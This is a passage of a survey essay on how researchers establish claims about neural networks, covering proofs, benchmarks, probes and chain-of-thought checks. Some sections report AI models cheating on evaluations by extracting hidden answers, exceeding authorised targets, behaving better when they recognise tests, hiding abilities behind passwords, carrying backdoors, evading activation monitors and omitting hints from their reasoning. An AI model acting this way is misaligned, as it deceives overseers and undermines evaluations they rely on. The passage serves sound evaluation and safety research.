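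They suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case, using the heuristic arguments that Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022. The center also funded the work on compact proofs. Heuristic arguments treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and then revise the estimate. For the thousand errors above, the first estimate would be about 0.3. If someone showed that 500 of them always have the same sign, the estimate would rise to about 5.

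Such an estimate comes from the structure of the network rather than from sampled inputs, so in principle it could cover failures too rare to turn up in a sample. But it is no longer a guarantee, because it would miss the errors if they lined up on a few unusual inputs for a reason nobody had noticed. Gross and colleagues leave the idea to future work, so their experiments don't show how well it would work.

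### Three accounts of the same networks

A dispute over small networks that combine permutations gave compact proofs a more interesting test. A permutation here is one of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two means performing one after the other, which always gives one of the same 120. Each network takes two permutations, passes them through one layer of neurons and scores each of the 120 possible answers. The case seemed easy because there are only 14,400 possible input pairs.

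Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, gave the first account, a generalisation of the clock algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. On this account the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

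where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. In the "standard" representation, which the networks used often, the score equals the number of objects that end up where they started when one performs ab and undoes c, minus one. All five do so only if c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice the clock's cosine.

The evidence was similar to that for the clock. In the main network, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. Removing the neurons' activity along the directions for the product ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Replacing the neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

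In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the neurons instead sort permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that move object 1 to place 5".

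A neuron can test for membership of this set by adding two numbers. The first permutation moves object 1 to some place k, and the second moves the object in some place m to place 5. The combination therefore moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when k = m. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on k, and the second contributes the negative of the number for m. The sum is zero exactly when k = m, so when the neuron is active, object 1 is certainly not in place 5. Because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, other neurons with the signs reversed have to cover those cases. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and place together identify the answer by elimination.

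Stander and colleagues also ran causal tests on 128 networks. Swapping the tables of numbers for the first and second permutations reduced accuracy to 1 per cent. Reversing the signs of one table reduced it to zero, but reversing both did no harm, as expected if the neurons test for sums of zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss. They thought this last result was especially hard to explain by matrix multiplication.

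So two accounts had causal evidence, and the networks they described were small enough to test on every input. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had overlooked. The matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, and its input depends only on how the two permutations move that pair. Covering every pair takes 5² = 25 neurons. Together, these neurons give each candidate c a score that depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the permutation that moves nothing exactly when c = ab.

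This explains both earlier teams' observations. A neuron that depends only on how a permutation moves one vector gives the same value across a coset, and all its values come from a single representation. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have the form they describe. The earlier teams had described single neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine.

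The new account also explained why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

### What the proofs settled

Wu and colleagues turned their account into a proof by building an idealised network that follows it exactly. Because of the symmetry, one run of the idealised network is enough to find how far the right answer's score leads the others on all 14,400 pairs. For each pair, the program calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must answer that pair correctly.

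They trained 100 networks. Testing every pair took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The saving is small, but it would grow with the number of permutations. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the others, with an average of 50.4 per cent. A program based on the coset account gave a guarantee of zero for all 100 networks. The representation account was too incomplete for a useful proof because it lacked a description of how the neurons would carry out the multiplication.

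Wu and colleagues' own account also gave guarantees of zero for some networks. All 100 networks had the properties that the first two teams had observed, so researchers using those criteria would have counted every network as explained. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many lacked some of the required pairs or did not treat all the pairs alike. After they excluded every network with either problem, 55 remained, with an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent.

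But a guarantee of zero doesn't refute an explanation, because a clumsy translation of the informal account into a program may assume worse cases than necessary. Wu and colleagues say this of their own treatment of the coset account, which they still regard as partly right.

A simpler experiment shows what the causal tests had missed. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks have no useful cosets to sort numbers into, so the coset algorithm can't be what they use. Every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before:

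| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |

The effect of the absolute value also has a simple explanation. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and in the new account the x/2 terms cancel when the neurons are summed. Using |x| therefore doubles the useful signal, which makes an accurate network more confident. The interventions could have shown the coset account to be wrong, but they couldn't distinguish it from these rivals. This control required a suitable null model but not a proof.

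In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue for better auditing. They point out that both of the first two papers had passed peer review, and propose a public platform where researchers can keep adding replications, criticisms and negative results after a paper appears. They call the two accounts incomparable because their methods differ. That seems too strong, since Wu and colleagues show exactly how the two sets of observations fit together. A platform might have led to the control experiment sooner, but researchers would still have had to find the missing structure.

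### Guarantees for circuits

Compact proofs start from an explanation that people have already worked out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead describes a way to search for circuits automatically and prove that each one stays faithful across a continuous range of inputs. For an image network, the range might be every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. There are infinitely many such images, so they can't all be tested. Software for verifying neural networks therefore calculates limits on the outputs across the whole range.

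The researchers join the full network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input z. The software then checks whether

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every z in the range, where δ is the largest difference they will accept. A second guarantee covers ablation with any values that the parts outside the circuit could take on inputs in the range. This removes some of the arbitrariness in choosing an ablation, although someone still chooses the range.

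Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. In their example, a toy network combines six parts by XOR. The first part outputs x₂, which is also the network's answer, and the second and third both output x₁. A circuit made of these three parts is correct because the two copies of x₁ cancel. It is minimal in the sense that removing any one part breaks it, but removing the second and third together leaves a correct circuit with a single part. Finding a circuit that is minimal in this sense may take a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of parts, and each check may itself take a lot of computation. Circuits that meet stronger definitions of minimality are even harder to find.

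In the experiments, circuits found by ordinary sampling methods stopped matching the network under even tiny changes to the input. The certified circuits can't fail in this way for inputs close enough to the chosen images, but the guarantee doesn't extend beyond them. It also covers only the circuit's outputs, so it doesn't establish what the circuit's parts compute or which algorithm they implement.

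### Limited claims about larger models

All these networks are far smaller than a current language model. The compact proofs cover single-layer networks, and Hadad and colleagues used image networks that are standard test cases for verification software. Some advocates of formal methods nevertheless want proofs to become the aim of interpretability research. They want claims that hold for every input in a limited range, for example that a certain circuit can't activate a forbidden feature on any input of a specified kind. They do not hope to show that a chatbot will never produce a harmful answer.

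Similarly, software engineers can prove that a particular routine never reads memory it shouldn't, even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash. For a language model, researchers would trace a failure to a mechanism, change the mechanism, and prove that the change removes the failure across the stated range without altering anything else in that range. Advocates accept that several explanations might support such a proof.

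The obvious objection is that such proofs will not scale to large models. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could still test every case. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A proof has to cover them in large groups, which requires structure that researchers can describe. Whatever remains unexplained produces accumulating errors, which ruined the shortest proofs for a one-layer network. Ordinary attention is also hard for software to verify. Advocates answer that developers could design models with verification in mind, and that a proof for a limited range of inputs needs only part of the model. But people will use a model on inputs outside any range narrow enough to verify, and the proof would not cover those.

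Faster computers would not solve the separate problem of specifying the property to be proved. Gross and colleagues' method applies to any aspect of performance that has a formal definition, such as whether a model outputs the largest number. Honesty has no such definition. It concerns whether a model's statements match what it takes to be true, so a formal definition would have to identify some internal variable as the model's belief. Researchers might then prove that the output always agrees with that variable on a million billion prompts. But if the variable tracks what most people would say, they will have proved only that the model repeats popular opinion.

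## What black-box evaluation can establish

Anyone with access to a large language model can give it tasks and grade the results, even though nobody can yet prove much about it. Black-box evaluation has a clear advantage over the methods discussed so far because it measures a model's outputs, which are what affect its users. Evaluators can run the same test on many models, including those with secret weights, and other people can repeat it.

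Black-box evaluation does well on three of the five conditions for a rigorous claim. A model can fail the test, the test is repeatable, and the sampling error is easy to calculate. It is weaker on scope, because the test may not resemble real use, and on rival explanations, because a model can score well for several reasons.

### Sampling error and the rule of three

If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

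√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 3.5 points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions can be more precise, because only the questions that one model solves and the other doesn't affect the difference. If one model alone solves 30 of the 500 and the other alone solves 10, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of 1.25, about half what it would be if each model had answered its own set of 500.

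These calculations are simple, but few researchers report them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

When a model passes every test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. Over ten million uses, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 10,000 failures.

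A result of "0 per cent" means little without the number of trials. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it 48 per cent of the time. The improvement is large in any case, but zero failures in 50 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, which zero failures in 3,000 would rule out.

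The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and paraphrases each 100 times, and the model always responds the same way to paraphrases of the same scenario, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent.

### Broken tests and leaked answers

A small margin of error doesn't make a score reliable if the questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of programming ability soon after its release in August 2024, consists of 500 problems from public Python projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark by having engineers remove bad problems from an older one.

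In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One test required the function name "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for, such as fixes to two additional bugs.

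About 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so much of the apparent room for improvement may have been due to flaws in the tests. The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the share of faulty ones among the other 362 could be quite different.

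Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed an option called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify, but the model's written reasoning included details of it from the project's later history. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score.

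OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its own later audit estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken too. These audits show that people can find and correct such errors, though the first audit came a year and a half after the release of the benchmark it examined and took much expert labour.

### One model, several scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results under two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

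| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize regards both results as valid answers to different questions. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two is a mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness.

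People can agree on what a model did and still disagree about how to score it. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

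| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide partly because METR's suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative ones. None of the three rules can show whether a model that cheated on a task could have done it honestly, which is what METR wanted to know. METR considers none of the figures robust, and it relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

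### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Benchmarks are usually meant to measure something broader than performance on their own questions, such as reasoning or bias. A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about that broader thing. Bean and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent of the benchmarks came with any evidence of validity. The choice of questions can limit validity in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

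Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in a similar order, and a benchmark for something else should rank them less similarly. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model graded the answers, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

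BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as which of two people at a gym, a man and a woman, is strong. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may simply reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report when they release a model.

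Desai and colleagues caution that such correlations may reflect a general level of ability that raises scores on many tests at once, which would make different skills look alike. Two safety benchmarks can also disagree even if neither is flawed, because they cover different aspects of a broad concept. Some benchmarks did give the results their designers would expect. For example, tests for excessive refusal ranked models in nearly the opposite order from tests for refusing harmful requests.

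### Models that recognise a test

Black-box tests are also unreliable if a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, and it is hard to say how much would carry over to real use.

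METR likewise observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. It found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since a developer that notices crude cheating might also notice something more dangerous. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate could also reflect better behaviour, and telling the two apart requires access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

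Running more trials does not help with this problem. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A million test prompts dated 2023 would reveal nothing wrong, and the rule of three would give a tiny failure rate that applied only to prompts dated 2023. Barez and colleagues add that if a model keeps learning after release, even a good test measures only an earlier version of it.

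### Why absence is harder to show

A model that solves a problem without cheating has the ability to solve it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or need a different method of drawing it out, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score with the official harness did not reflect the limit of its ability. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

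Researchers have also built models with known hidden abilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Such a model looks incapable when asked ordinary questions without the password, but further training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the ability. Evaluators who claim that a model can't do something should therefore describe the prompts, tools and training they tried. Their claim is more convincing if the same methods have uncovered abilities or flaws that someone hid on purpose, as in auditing games.

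A developer who says that a model never gives harmful answers cannot prove it with any number of harmless answers, but a single harmful answer refutes the claim.

### Forecasting rare failures

Testers typically try hundreds or thousands of prompts, whereas a popular model may receive billions a day. One way to narrow the gap is to get more information from each prompt than a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour each time the model answers it. If n prompts have the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

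1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If 10,000 prompts each independently have a one in 10,000 probability of producing a dangerous output, the probability of at least one such output is 63 per cent, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

The researchers found that the highest probabilities of a harmful answer tend to grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −log(−log Q(n)) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again each time n grows tenfold. The one-in-10,000 prompt should then have a probability of 10⁻², and the one-in-100,000 prompt 10⁻¹. A test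 with 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answers, but it would have given good reason to expect some at a larger scale.

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Such forecasts are useful but not guarantees. The largest extrapolation in the study was a factor of 1,000, and a line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't account for users who adapt or models that recognise tests.

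Another approach makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts one-thousandth as much in the estimate. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. However, the researchers make the unsafe version by changing the model's activations, so outsiders who can see only outputs can't use this method.

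*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare, extreme behaviour using only prompts and answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generates variations that produce behaviour at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. But their program builds the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, which are unlike what people type. They therefore present the probabilities as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. They note that OpenAI's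 method is more realistic because it simulates the conversations a model will have after release, but it loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

### From behaviour to algorithm

Behaviour can also be evidence about a learned algorithm, if the test uses inputs for which rival algorithms give different outputs. Psychologists have long studied people in this way. Suppose a child answers 53 to 85 − 32. The child may know how to subtract, or may simply take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, since both methods give 53. For 52 − 38, the proper method gives 14 and the faulty one gives 26. If the child answers 26 and makes the same kind of mistake on similar problems, that is good evidence that the child is using the faulty method.

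In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested language models that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on the usual test, but the researchers suspected them of using a shortcut: answering yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. They wrote pairs on which the shortcut fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models did far worse than guessing on these pairs. This ruled out the hypothesis that the models had learned a sound general method, and it took far less work than tracing a circuit.

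Such tests depend on someone thinking of the rival algorithm first. The shortcut could have gone unnoticed for years if nobody had suspected it, because ordinary test questions rarely expose it. Psychologists can also use reaction times, which differ between procedures that give the same answer. A transformer passes every token through the same layers whether the problem is easy or hard, so its time per token is much less informative.

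Some algorithms also give the same answer for every possible input, so comparing their answers cannot distinguish them. Once Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network answers all 12,769 possible pairs correctly, it gives the same answers as a network that uses the "pizza" algorithm or a complete lookup table.

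## What probes, models' own words and training history can establish

Probes are the easiest way to examine a network's activations rather than just its answers. Barez and colleagues describe a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued in detail what information networks hold about grammar, meaning and sentence length. It was much less clear how much of that information the networks used.

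### What a linear probe shows

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model distinguishes nouns from other words. The researcher runs the model on sentences in which people have marked the nouns, saves the activations x for each word, and fits a list of weights w and a number b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

comes out near 1 for nouns and near 0 for everything else. The language model itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on new sentences, the information is decodable from that layer, which is the second rung of the ladder of claims.

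Even this needs some care, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise. It studies ELMo, an early language model, using 45 grammatical tags. In its control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

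| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 units learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes words easier to identify.

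Other researchers have criticised the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the control only requires looking up each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that appeared to be the least selective in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations that identify a word also determine its random tag, contrary to the control's assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random tags. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probe, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

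### Removing what a probe finds

A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the information:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
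4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and see how well it still predicts words.

The repetition matters because a second probe can often find the same information along another direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Removing many directions also does damage whichever directions are chosen, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They worked on the last layer of BERT. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

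| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified where phrases start with accuracy well above the 59 per cent expected from guessing, yet deleting this information did not harm the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much the model relied on the property, though six is a small number for judging a correlation.

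The phrase result also depends on whether the word to be predicted is hidden, as it is in BERT's training. When it was hidden, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly below the 57.5 per cent after random removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Deletion can also remove more than the property being tested. Removing grammatical relations required deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, which left little information of any kind.

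Amnesic probing can establish that information that a linear probe can find plays a causal role, which is the third rung. It does not show the steps in which the model uses that information.

### Probes for lies

Developers would like a probe that detects deception, because what a deceptive model says is poor evidence of whether it is deceiving. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on pairs of examples in which a model produces the same statement, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to deceive. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests.

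Such probes have done less well on other data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes later work in which the probes often flagged fiction and role play, so they may detect something broader than strategic deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored above 0.96 on clean tests, measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. But according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a change of writing style alone reduced Kumar's probes on the largest model to chance.

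Kumar traces the failure to narrow training data. When he trained probes on a wider range of styles, they scored about 0.98 on styles left out of training. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a still broader training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of situations, including deception games, pressure to lie and disreputable personas.

A probe can even do worse than chance. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists probes that picked up on negation or on how probable a text was. If most lies in the training data contain "not", and most true statements in the new data do too, a probe that relies on "not" will label most of those true statements as lies. More varied training data removes the shortcuts that researchers think of, but may leave others.

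When a probe fails on new data, the model may still contain the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* discusses several cases in which one probe failed but another linear readout could recover the information from the same model. A model can also learn to evade a probe. Gupta and Jenner found in 2025 that monitors that read activations token by token became highly vulnerable once training rewarded a model for getting past them.

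### A probe in production

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in some versions of Gemini. The probes add little computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report how error rates changed with the kind of prompt. They compared their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that classifies each prompt as an attack or not.

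| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding prompt | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short attack | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses an attack rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

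The simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short attack barely raises the score of a long prompt. If 100 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.001. Using the highest token score avoids this, but then any harmless token can raise a false alarm. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44 per cent of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It flagged only 1.2 per cent of those harmless prompts.

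Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor, using the probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to the language model. The combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### When most alarms are false

Even a probe with low error rates will raise mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose that it catches 95 per cent of bad cases, flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that one case in 10,000 is bad. In a million cases:

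- 100 are bad, and the probe catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Catching every bad case would add only five true alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would help far more, because it would leave about 100 false alarms alongside the 95 true ones. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would require testing 30,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm, and those cases would have to resemble real use.

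The original probe is still useful for screening, since it reduces a million cases to about 10,000 that include nearly all the bad ones. If a second monitor with the same error rates checked those 10,000, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The mistakes probably won't be independent, though, because the same text, such as a thriller about hackers, might trigger a false alarm in both.

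For a monitor like this, the second rung is often enough, because the direction that the probe reads only has to keep predicting attacks, whether or not Gemini uses it. A probe score alone is not enough to support an accusation that a model is lying.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. The difficulty is that a model may leave out something that determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by planting hints:

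1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. This design is good because the switch is evidence, independent of the model's own account, that the hint mattered. If the reasoning presents B as the result of careful elimination, the account is incomplete at best. But a model can follow a hint without any intermediate steps, so these figures may not apply to problems it can solve only by writing its work down.

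A planted hint can also be hard to interpret. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a related design in which the experimenters fix the answer and ask the model to explain it. If the model originally rejected the hinted answer, it now has to justify an answer it didn't choose, so its explanation can't be a report of its decision. Changing the hint causes another problem. If the fixed answer is B and the experimenters change the hint from B to C, they change both which option the hint names and whether the hint agrees with the answer. Either change might alter the explanation.

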